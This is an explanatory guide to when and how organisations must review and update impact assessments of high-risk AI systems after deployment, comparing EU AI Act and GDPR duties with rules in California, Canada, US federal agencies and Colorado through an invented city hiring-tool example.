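# Reviewing and updating the impact assessment of a high-risk AI system after deployment

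## What an impact assessment contains and why it goes out of date

An impact assessment of an AI system is a written analysis of how its use may harm people, the measures against that harm, and the risk that remains after those measures. Organisations write one before they use a system for important decisions, such as whom to interview or who receives a benefit. The system may stay in use for years while the software, the staff and the public change, so someone has to check whether the assessment is still accurate. The main European Union rules come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text with the changes marked.

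### Risk and residual risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. It gives no formula for combining them, so an assessor has to weigh them by judgement. Both depend partly on things outside the software. For example, if a benefits office uses a tool to flag suspicious claims, a wrongly flagged claimant may get a phone call or lose a month's income, depending on what the office does with flags. The risk therefore differs even though the tool's error rate is the same.

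*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) separates material harm, which is physical or financial, from immaterial harm to such things as privacy, mental health and social equality. It adds that different groups often see the same risk differently, which makes severity hard to judge without consulting them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for researchers, gives the example of a personalised medicine system that under-represents some groups of patients, which may damage both their right to health and their right to non-discrimination.

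A mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. In an invented example, a city buys a tool that screens job applications. Each year 10,000 qualified people apply, and the tool wrongly rejects 4% of them, or 400 people. As a mitigation, recruiters review every rejection and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, which leaves 100 qualified people wrongly rejected each year. Those 100 rejections are the part of the residual risk that is easy to count.

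Under Article 9 of the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must reduce the residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Article sets no numerical threshold and covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. The supplier has little control over whether the city's recruiters have time to read the rejections, so the city cannot rely only on the supplier's finding that the residual risk is acceptable.

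### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act calls the supplier the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which here is the city. An organisation that builds a tool for itself and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer.

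A high-risk system is one that the law subjects to stricter duties because of its use. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. The category also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people cannot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a hiring tool may be high-risk wherever it materially influences the decision, so keeping a human in charge of the final decision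 is not enough to exclude it.

### Three documents with different authors

The same system can have three kinds of assessment, and a reviewer who works from the wrong one will look for information its author was not required to include.

| Document | Author | Question to answer | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Provider | Does the system meet the AI Act's technical and organisational requirements? | Supervisory authorities and, for some systems, an outside certification body |
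| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Certain deployers | What may our use of this system do to the rights of the people it affects? | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | Controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Is this processing necessary and proportionate, and what risks does it create for people? | The controller's management and data protection officer, and the data protection authority when it asks |

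For hiring, credit and benefits tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved. The deployer receives instructions for use, which must state the intended purpose (the use, context and conditions the provider specifies for the system), the expected level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The deployer relies on this information in its own assessments, so if the provider's accuracy figure is wrong for the city's applicants, the city's documents will contain the same error.

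Article 27 of the Act requires a FRIA from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from any deployer that uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The city must write a FRIA for its hiring tool, but a private shoe retailer using the same tool need not. The idea is older than the Act, and Mantelero (2024) examines its roots and the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Mantelero later traces it back to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final. The duty to carry out a FRIA applies from December 2027.

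The DPIA comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from a Catalan network for data protection officers, gives a fair idea of what a DPIA contains. Its data protection part covers the purpose and legal basis of the processing, whether the organisation collects more data than it needs, how long it keeps the data, the views of the people concerned, and the controls that let them see, correct or erase their data. A DPIA starts from the data, whereas a FRIA starts from the use of the system.

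In practice the city would write both, and much of the content overlaps. Under the amending regulation, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), a deployer may therefore cross-reference its DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts across. This saves work at the start but causes problems later. If a colleague rewrites a section of the DPIA that the FRIA refers to, the content of the FRIA changes even though nobody has opened it. If the section was copied instead, the FRIA keeps the old version. A reviewer therefore needs both documents.

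### The six elements of a FRIA

Before first use, Article 27(1) requires the deployer to set out:

1. the work processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose (for the city, sorting applications before interviews);
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which kinds of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms that those people risk, taking the provider's information into account;
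5. how humans will oversee the system, following the instructions for use;
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible inside the organisation and how people can complain.

Ferrigno and colleagues regard the fourth element as the crucial one. They propose completing it with a what-if analysis, which involves starting with a broad setting such as law enforcement, dividing it into specific uses such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence, and asking what obligations each use might breach and what rights it might damage. On this view, a system's risk depends on the scenario in which it is used. This seems right, and it explains why a deployer cannot simply copy the provider's risk analysis. Their summary of Article 27 is less reliable as a checklist because it includes a six-week period for outside bodies to comment, which is not in the Act.

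A deployer can complete all six elements correctly without anyone recording whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or why. A later reviewer needs that judgement to have something to compare the new situation with.

### The assumptions underneath

Each element describes conditions on the day it was written. The descriptions rest on assumptions about the model, the data, the people affected, the staff and the safeguards, and any of these assumptions can stop being true while the document stays the same. The examples below use the same fictional city and are also invented.

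The FRIA contains the accuracy figure for the model version the city bought. In March the provider installs an update, and the new version gives lower scores to people with career gaps. The accuracy figure in the FRIA is now out of date because it was for the previous version.

A system's input data can change even when the system is not updated. The city redesigns its application form and makes the box for years of experience optional. Many applicants skip it, and the tool treats a blank as zero. This is a sudden case of drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how its outputs relate to what is true. Slower drift is harder to spot. For example, a new vocational diploma that was absent from the training data might appear in a few more applications each year. The Act makes deployers responsible for ensuring that input data are relevant and representative, but only as far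 as they control those data.

Then a factory outside the city closes, and hundreds of workers in their fifties apply for jobs. The assessors had described the applicants as mostly recent graduates and had considered the harms to graduates. Age discrimination is now a much larger concern than it was in the original analysis.

Assumptions about staffing are perhaps the easiest to let go out of date, since people rarely think of a resignation as a change to an AI system. When one of the city's two recruiters leaves, the other has time to recheck only 40 per cent of the rejections, and may do so less carefully under pressure. The Act requires providers to design their systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but that awareness doesn't give the remaining recruiter more time.

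One safeguard is an e-mail address where rejected applicants can complain, but the messages go to the recruiter who left. The number of recorded complaints therefore falls to zero, which looks like an improvement when charted each quarter.

The city can detect only some of these failures itself. A manager can count recruiters and test an e-mail address in a morning, but only the provider knows exactly what the March update changed. The problem is worse for a deployer that relies on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, as Article 27 allows in similar cases, because the assumptions in it may describe another place from the start.

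### Checking, updating and deciding again

People use "review" to mean three different things. Checking means comparing the system's actual operation with the assessment. Updating means correcting facts in the document. Deciding again means using the corrected facts to judge whether the use is still acceptable, and being willing to conclude that it isn't.

The loss of the recruiter shows why it matters to keep them apart. A manager checks the records and finds that staff review only 40 per cent of the rejections, although the FRIA promises that they review all of them. The manager corrects the figure in the FRIA. If the remaining recruiter still catches three out of four mistakes among the rejections she sees, she catches 120 of the 400 mistakes a year, and 280 qualified people lose their chance instead of 100. The FRIA is now accurate, but the city accepted a risk of 100 such losses a year,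 and nobody has accepted 280.

The Act treats checking, updating and reassessing unevenly. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the operation of a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. This is a form of checking, but against the instructions rather than the FRIA, so a city that monitors faithfully could still miss the dead e-mail address, which the provider has no reason to mention. Under Article 27(2), when the deployer considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information. The provision does not expressly require the deployer to judge again whether the use is acceptable, although correcting the facts seems to have little point if nobody with the power to stop the system reads them. The rules on review determine exactly when these duties arise.

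A new decision can also be due when the facts about the system haven't changed. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that fundamental rights need to be interpreted in light of current social values, so a harm that seemed minor at first may no longer seem minor five years later. The alternatives to the system can also change. Suppose the city accepted 100 wrongful rejections a year because its recruiters made 150 when they screened by hand. If a neighbouring city then finds a way to screen the same number of applicants with only 30, the comparison with hand screening no longer justifies the decision, even though all six elements of the first city's FRIA may still be correct.

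## When European Union law requires a review

Three provisions of European Union law require organisations to revisit an impact assessment while a system is in use. Article 27(2) of the AI Act applies to certain deployers, Article 35(11) of the GDPR to controllers, and Article 9 of the AI Act to providers. As of December 2026, only the GDPR duty is in force. The July amendment postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for regulated products.

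### Who must update a FRIA

Article 27 applies to private companies only when they provide public services or use AI to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most private employers therefore have no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to update, even when they use AI to reject applicants or evaluate staff.

The Article also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A public hospital can therefore use a diagnostic system on thousands of patients without a FRIA, but it needs one for software that ranks job applicants.

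It is unclear when a private organisation with a public role needs a FRIA. The Act's preamble names education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private organisations may provide public services. A private hospital that uses software to screen nurses for jobs, for example, probably needs a FRIA even though hiring is not itself a public service, because Article 27 refers to the kind of organisation and not to the task.

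An employer that Article 27 does not cover may still have to review its use of AI, because the GDPR applies to the employer and other worker protections may too. Article 2(11) in Osborne Clarke's amended text allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and it allows collective agreements that do the same. A reviewer at a private company should check the GDPR, national law and any collective agreement before concluding that no duty exists.

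### What the word "considers" leaves to the deployer

Article 27(2) requires an update only if the deployer "considers" that something has changed or gone out of date. It sets no interval for checking and no deadline for finishing the update.

It also sets no minimum size for a change. If the city's FRIA describes two recruiters and one leaves, the description is out of date, even if the effect on applicants is small. But only changes to the six elements require an update, so the neighbouring city's better screening method would not oblige the first city to act.

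A deployer might try to avoid the duty to update its FRIA by never checking whether it is out of date. Suppose the recruiter has left and the complaints address no longer works, but for three years nobody at the city has compared the FRIA with what the staff do. Read literally, Article 27(2) does not yet require anything, because nobody has considered whether the FRIA is out of date. The wording of neighbouring provisions gives this reading some support. Article 20 applies to providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, and Article 26(5) applies when deployers "have reason to consider" that using the system presents a risk. "Reason to consider" makes an organisation answerable for what it should have noticed, and Article 27(2) omits the phrase.

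Even so, the literal reading is hard to accept. Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system, so they will usually have the relevant facts. If a manager has a report showing that staff recheck only 40 per cent of rejections, the city can hardly claim that it still considered "all rejections" accurate. If deployers could escape the duty by not paying attention, it would also add very little to the assessment before first use. No court has settled the point, because the duty does not yet apply.

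The wording does seem to let the deployer judge borderline facts. If the share of applicants over fifty rises from 10 to 14 per cent, reasonable people could disagree about whether the affected groups have changed. A city that looked at the figures and decided against an update could defend that decision. It would be in a much weaker position if it had never looked, so setting a date for checking is safer, even though the Act does not require one.

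Updating the assessment may require more than editing, because the fourth element is the specific harms that people risk. When the recruiter leaves, the city wrongly rejects a larger number of qualified people, and it must analyse the risk again to correct that element.

A deployer that relied on another organisation's FRIA cannot wait for that organisation to revise it, because the duty to update depends on how the deployer itself uses the system.

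### Whether the authority must receive the update

Once the deployer has performed "the assessment referred to in paragraph 1", Article 27(3) requires it to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. The authority may exempt a deployer in the exceptional cases covered by Article 46(1), which allows urgent use of a system before its conformity assessment is complete. Paragraph 2 covers updates to the assessment, but neither it nor paragraph 3 mentions a second notification.

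The text suggests that a deployer need not give notice of an update, because the legislators placed both rules side by side and attached notification only to the assessment before first use. It would also be odd to require a formal notice for every minor correction, such as a change to a job title.

The purpose of notification, however, suggests that authorities should receive updates. Without them, an authority's file becomes less accurate each year, and other bodies depend on what the authority knows. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, points out that when market surveillance authorities identify risks to fundamental rights, they must inform and cooperate with "Article 77 bodies", the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. An authority can't do this well with a template from before the city lost half its reviewers.

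The argument for a second notification is strongest when the deployer has in effect redone the assessment, with new harms or new safeguards. Until someone settles the question, sending the authority any update that changes the account of the risks is a precaution that takes little effort. Deployers that are public authorities also have to keep a summary of the FRIA's findings current in the EU database of high-risk systems, so a city that updates its summary without notifying the authority could leave two official records in conflict.

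### The draft template of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft FRIA template and a draft explanatory notice. The Commission says the template follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the notice gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their systems.

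The announcement repeats the condition for updates in Article 27(2), including the word "considers". It adds that deployers must update the information "in the template", which makes resubmission easy because the authority received the same form. But its passage on notification refers to the preparation of the FRIA and does not extend the duty to later versions.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the rule as requiring an update if relevant elements change during use. The law's wording is looser, because it requires an update only if the deployer considers that they have changed. The newsletter's version is still a sensible rule for a deployer to follow.

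The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, so deployers can still ask the Commission to clarify whether they must resubmit an updated template. Separate guidelines on the practical obligations of providers and deployers could also answer the question. The Commission lists them as in preparation in the document from the Council of the EU. It also plans to offer the final version of the template as an automated tool on its AI Act information platform.

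### When the GDPR requires a review

Article 35(11) of the GDPR applies to any controller that needs a DPIA, public or private, so it covers the shoe retailer that has no FRIA. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) set out nine criteria for recognising high-risk processing. The Working Party was the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Its criteria include scoring people, for example on their performance at work, and making automated decisions that may exclude them. A hiring tool fits the first and may fit the second, depending on how much the recruiters decide themselves. Where the need for a DPIA is unclear, the guidelines recommend carrying one out.

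Under Article 35(11), the controller must, where necessary, review whether the processing still follows the DPIA, "at least when there is a change of the risk". Unlike the condition in Article 27(2), this one doesn't depend on what the organisation considers, so the duty arises even if the controller fails to notice that the risk has changed. The controller may not know about a change until it looks, and the Working Party expects controllers to assess their risks continuously.

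A change in risk triggers a review under Article 35(11), but the text requires only a check that the processing matches the DPIA. Suppose a court gives job applicants stronger rights and the city changes nothing. The processing would still match the DPIA, but the DPIA's conclusions might be wrong. The Working Party avoids this gap by treating revision of the DPIA itself as critical to maintaining protection over time. It also notes that a change in risk can make a DPIA necessary for processing that never had one. This broader reading makes more sense, because checking only whether people are following the old plan would be a strange response to a change in risk.

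The guidelines list many changes that may change the risk. *At what point in time does the DPIA need to be carried*, from the research project PANELFIT, adds others and separates changes in the processing from changes in how well the mitigations work. PANELFIT is not a regulator, so its list is only advice. The examples about the city are invented.

| What changes | Example at the city | Named by |
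|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managers start using applicants' scores to allocate training places | Article 29 Working Party, PANELFIT |
| Data, recipients or transfers abroad | The provider moves stored applications outside the EU | Article 29 Working Party |
| Number of people affected | Applications double after the city advertises online | PANELFIT |
| Groups vulnerable to discrimination | Factory workers in their fifties begin to apply | Article 29 Working Party |
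| Effect of automated decisions | The city stops letting rejected applicants reapply within a year | Article 29 Working Party |
| Software or infrastructure | The provider installs the March update | PANELFIT |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | New recruiters do not know which data they may disclose | PANELFIT |
| Law | A court decision changes how the GDPR applies to scores | PANELFIT |

A reviewer can use the table as a set of questions, though no list will be complete. Some of the changes reduce risk. The Working Party gives the example of decisions that are no longer automated. In such a case, the controller may conclude that the processing no longer needs a DPIA, but only after a review.

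If the tool's supplier handles applicants' data on the city's behalf, the supplier is a processor under the GDPR. It must help the city, as controller, with the DPIA and provide the necessary information. The city can rely on this duty when it asks what the March update changed. The city must also seek the advice of its data protection officer and, where appropriate, the views of the people concerned.

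Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a fixed interval for reviews, but the guidelines recommend regular reassessment as good practice. Fines for breaches of the DPIA rules can reach €10 million or, for a company, 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a controller must consult the authority again

An organisation can normally carry out a review under Article 35(11) without consulting the data protection authority. The Working Party reads Article 36 together with the GDPR's preamble and concludes that a controller must consult the authority if the residual risk is high, meaning the risk that remains after the controller has done everything it can to reduce it. Read literally, Article 36 would send almost every DPIA to the authority, because it requires consultation when processing would cause a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it.

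Under the guidelines, either of two signs may be enough to show that the residual risk is unacceptably high. The first is that people may suffer significant or even irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, such as a layoff or financial jeopardy. The second is that it seems obvious the harm will occur, for instance because the organisation has not fixed a well-known security flaw.

Losing a recruiter raises the number of qualified people the city wrongly rejects from 100 to 280 a year. These rejections are certain to occur and may be serious for some applicants. If the city hires another recruiter and the number falls back to 100, it has probably dealt with the increase and need not consult the authority about it. If it can't afford another recruiter and has no other effective measure, it should assess whether the residual risk is now high. If so, it must consult the authority,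 even if it already did so when it first introduced the tool.

Article 36 is easiest to apply to a planned change. *Data protection impact assessment*, a short explanation from the European Data Protection Board, states that the controller must consult before proceeding. A city that wants to extend the tool to a new group of applicants can wait for the answer. The Article fits less well when the risk rises during use, because the controller cannot consult an authority before processing that has already begun. The most defensible course is to consult as soon as the review finds a high residual risk and to suspend the processing that causes it. The city's recruiters could sort applications by hand in the meantime.

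If the authority believes that the processing would break the GDPR, it must give written advice within eight weeks. It may extend this deadline by six weeks for complex processing. It can also use its enforcement powers, including banning the processing. If the authority does not respond, the controller remains responsible for its own assessment.

Article 36(5) allows national law to require consultation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health, even when the residual risk is low. A benefits office should therefore check its national rules before deciding that a changed system needs no outside scrutiny.

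### The provider's continuing duty

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the high-risk system, with "regular systematic review and updating", whether or not a particular event has occurred. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also evaluate any risks that appear in the data it collects after the system is on the market.

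Suppose the provider of the hiring tool has forty customers and sees that, since the March update, applicants with career gaps have received lower scores at all of them. The provider must evaluate this risk, decide whether to retrain the model or restrict its use, and consider what risk remains. The remaining risk must be acceptable each time the provider repeats this process, so each round requires a new decision. Article 27(2) does not expressly require the deployer to make such a decision.

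The Article does not specify how often a "regular" review must take place. An annual review may be adequate for a tool that rarely changes, but if the provider releases a new version every month, most versions would go unreviewed while in use.

A technical standard may eventually make the duty more precise. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes prEN 18228, a draft standard on AI risk management that covers the entire lifecycle and includes risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The standards bodies finalised the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. A provider that follows a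 harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, but this presumption is not yet available for Article 9.

A standard may not settle what counts as a risk to fundamental rights. d.pia.lab, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects in its submission *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025) that Article 9 depends on this notion while its meaning remains unclear. This matters for reviews because a provider can measure whether an error rate has risen from 4 to 6 per cent, but it needs some account of the right at stake to say how much worse the risk has become.

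Article 9 does not require the provider to send its revised analysis to anyone. Deployers learn of new risks mainly through the instructions for use, and separate rules govern incident reports and corrective action. When the city receives revised instructions, it should compare them with the fourth element of its FRIA, which has to take the provider's information into account. A deployer with enough bargaining power could also use the contract to require the provider to report changes in its risk findings, since a provider may revise its analysis well before the instructions.

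### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026), less than a week before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament gives the late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025.

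The later date matters for Article 9 but not for Article 27, which does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of the product. Article 9 will not apply to cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B of Annex I, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the legislation on those products. For products in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 9, where product legislation already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. A reviewer of an AI medical device will need to check them as well as the text of Article 9.

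The amendment also changed how a FRIA relates to a DPIA. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* gives the original wording, under which the FRIA had to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. A deployer could read this as permission to leave the overlapping parts out of the FRIA. The new Article 27(4) lets the deployer either cross-reference or copy those parts, which suggests that they belong to the FRIA wherever the text is stored.

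Whoever finishes a DPIA review under Article 35(11) should therefore check under Article 27(2) whether any element of the FRIA has also changed. If the FRIA cross-refers to a section of the DPIA, the deployer would do well to attach that section when notifying the market surveillance authority, which can't read it if it receives only the section number.

The two duties otherwise remain separate, with different conditions and authorities. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on DPIAs in place, so an updated FRIA does not replace a DPIA review. The GDPR may change soon. In a September 2026 press release, the Austrian Green party urged Austria to reject a leaked Council draft on the use of personal data for AI (Grüne, 2026). That draft belongs to a separate proposal, and a reviewer should check whether its final version amends Article 35 or 36 of the GDPR.

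Until December 2027, a city that already uses a hiring tool has to review its data protection impact assessment but has no duty under the AI Act to write or update a fundamental rights impact assessment. Transitional rules govern systems already in use on that date.

| Duty and who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Addressee | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a FRIA: deployers covered by Article 27 | First use of the system | Before deployment, with notification once the FRIA is complete | Market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
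| Update the FRIA, Article 27(2): the same deployers | The deployer considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date | None stated | None stated; sending significant updates to the market surveillance authority is prudent | 2 December 2027 |
| Review the DPIA, GDPR Article 35(11): controllers | Where necessary, and at least when the risk changes | None stated | None outside the organisation, unless Article 36 applies | In force |
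| Consult the authority, GDPR Article 36: controllers | The residual risk is high, or national law requires consultation | Before the processing; for a risk that rises during use, as soon as the review finds it | Data protection authority | In force |
| Review and update risk management, Article 9: providers | None needed, because the duty is continuous | Regularly, with no fixed interval | None under Article 9 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for regulated products, with exceptions |

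## When other countries' rules require a review

Unlike the European duties, California's rules set a fixed interval between reviews and a number of days for updating an assessment. Canada and the US federal government leave the schedule to the organisation that uses the system. Colorado has replaced its AI law with one that no longer requires an impact assessment. Organisations active in South Korea or Australia should separately check South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Australian government's AI policy.

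### California's two deadlines

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) requires a business to complete a risk assessment, the agency's term for an impact assessment, before it starts certain kinds of processing, such as selling personal data or using software to make significant decisions about people. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). A business that started such processing before then and continues it has until 31 December 2027 to complete its first assessment.

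The business must then review the assessment at least once every three years and update it as necessary. After a material change it must update the assessment as soon as feasible, and no later than 45 calendar days after the change. The regulations treat a change as material if it does any of the following:

- creates new negative impacts;
- makes impacts that the business has already identified more likely or more serious;
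- makes the safeguards less effective.

The negative impacts are impacts on privacy in a broad sense. The regulations' examples include unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities and emotional distress, so a hiring tool's wrongful rejections would count. The definition sets no minimum size for the increase in risk. It covers only changes for the worse, although the regulations list a new purpose as a possible example without specifying whether it must add risk. Another example is a large number of complaints about privacy risks, so a business can't wait for its own measurements to confirm a problem.

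The 45 days run from the change, so a business that discovers two months later that a software update was harmful has already missed the deadline, even if it acts the same day. The rule is harder to apply to slow drift, because nobody can say on which day the drift became material.

The regulations do not apply to government bodies, so they would not cover a city. They could cover a large shoe retailer, depending on how its recruiters work. Software counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A recruiter's involvement takes a tool outside that definition only if the recruiter can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Suppose the retailer's two recruiters do this for every application. If one leaves and 60 per cent of the rejections go out unchecked,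 the software is making those decisions alone. Losing a recruiter can therefore mean that the retailer needs a risk assessment it didn't need before, as well as make an existing assessment out of date.

A provider that supplies decision software trained on personal data must give the business all the available facts needed for the business's own assessment. But the regulations don't expressly require the provider to announce each update, so the business should require notice in its contract, as a European deployer might.

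Someone authorized to take part in deciding whether the processing will start must also approve the assessment. This wording fits a new system better than an update to an existing one. But the assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, so the safer reading is that a material change requires a new decision as well as a corrected document.

The business keeps most of this work internal but must submit a yearly filing to the CPPA. The filing gives the number of assessments the business conducted or updated, the categories of personal data involved, and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments. The first filing covers 2026 and 2027 and is due by 1 April 2028. The CPPA or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to send them.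 Violations are subject to the remedies in the state's privacy act.

A business that has a European DPIA can reuse it if it adds whatever else the Californian rules require, such as the approver's name and position. The Californian deadlines then apply to that assessment too.

According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), separate duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. These include notifying the people affected and, with exceptions, letting them opt out. The duty to review risk assessments is already in force.

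### Canada's schedule without an interval

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. The result determines which of the directive's other requirements apply, so a reassessment can impose new duties.

The April 2024 text of the directive requires the department to review and update the assessment "on a scheduled basis", including when the system's functionality or scope changes. It sets no maximum interval, so a department that scheduled a review every five years would seem to comply with the wording, but would have trouble defending that interval for a system whose data changed every month.

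Canada's event trigger is narrower than California's. It covers changes to a system's functionality, such as a new scoring function added by the provider, and changes to its scope, such as a department extending the tool to a new benefit. On an ordinary reading, it doesn't cover a staff shortage or a shift in who applies, though either can raise the risk. Canada's scheduled review therefore has to catch many of the changes that would start the 45-day period in California.

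Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that significantly modifies a system it developed or bought after 1 April 2020 must verify that the modified system complies with the directive. In practice, this means a new and updated assessment. The department may also have to revise its privacy and security assessments, its legal advice and its analysis of effects on different groups, and it may need further mitigations.

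The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes earlier changes that extended the directive to internal services, including hiring, and required departments to publish the assessment before launch. Those changes also set a two-year period for reviewing the directive itself, which is separate from the interval at which a department must review its own assessments.

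The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes requiring the responsible assistant deputy minister, a senior official, to approve an assessment before publication. It would also add approval to the clause on reviews and updates. A reviewer should check whether the directive's current text requires this approval.

It is less clear whether a department must publish an update. The 2024 text requires the department to release the assessment's final results and doesn't limit this to the first version, so the natural reading is that it must publish each update too. But the clause on reviews doesn't mention publication, much as the EU's rule on updating a FRIA doesn't mention notification.

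### Stopping non-compliant systems in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that tools for screening applicants for federal jobs are high-impact, and human oversight doesn't by itself exclude them. The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies from its practices for high-impact AI and does not cover AI in national security systems. Limited pilot programmes are also exempt under certain conditions.

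The US Office of Management and Budget requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically. Each agency chooses its own interval for reassessment but must record the schedule in the assessment, along with requirements for reassessing after a significant modification. An employee who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

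A modification is significant if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become "misleading to users, overseers, or individuals affected". This includes changes in the context of use as well as changes in the software. A reviewer can apply the definition by checking whether the existing document would now mislead a reader. The city's FRIA would, because it contains an outdated promise that staff review every rejection.

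Agencies must also monitor a system for changes to its software, data and context of use. Canada's clause on reviews and California's rules on updating contain no similar requirement, although both depend on someone noticing changes.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and reassess it when conditions change significantly. Under the main text, agencies have 30 days to report to OMB after granting or revoking a waiver, but the list of deadlines at the end counts the 30 days from a significant modification. An agency that reports on both occasions complies with either version.

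The written requirement to stop is severe, but enforcement depends on the government itself. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant can't rely on it to force a reassessment.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, and Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Risk management remained a requirement after the change of president, but the wording changed. OMB can change it again without new legislation, so an agency should check that M-25-21 is still current before relying on its definitions.

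### What remains of Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. As of December 2026, the new law's duties on providers and deployers are not yet in force. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that start date in late November.

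Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments. A reviewer using a checklist based on the 2024 law will look for a document that is no longer required.

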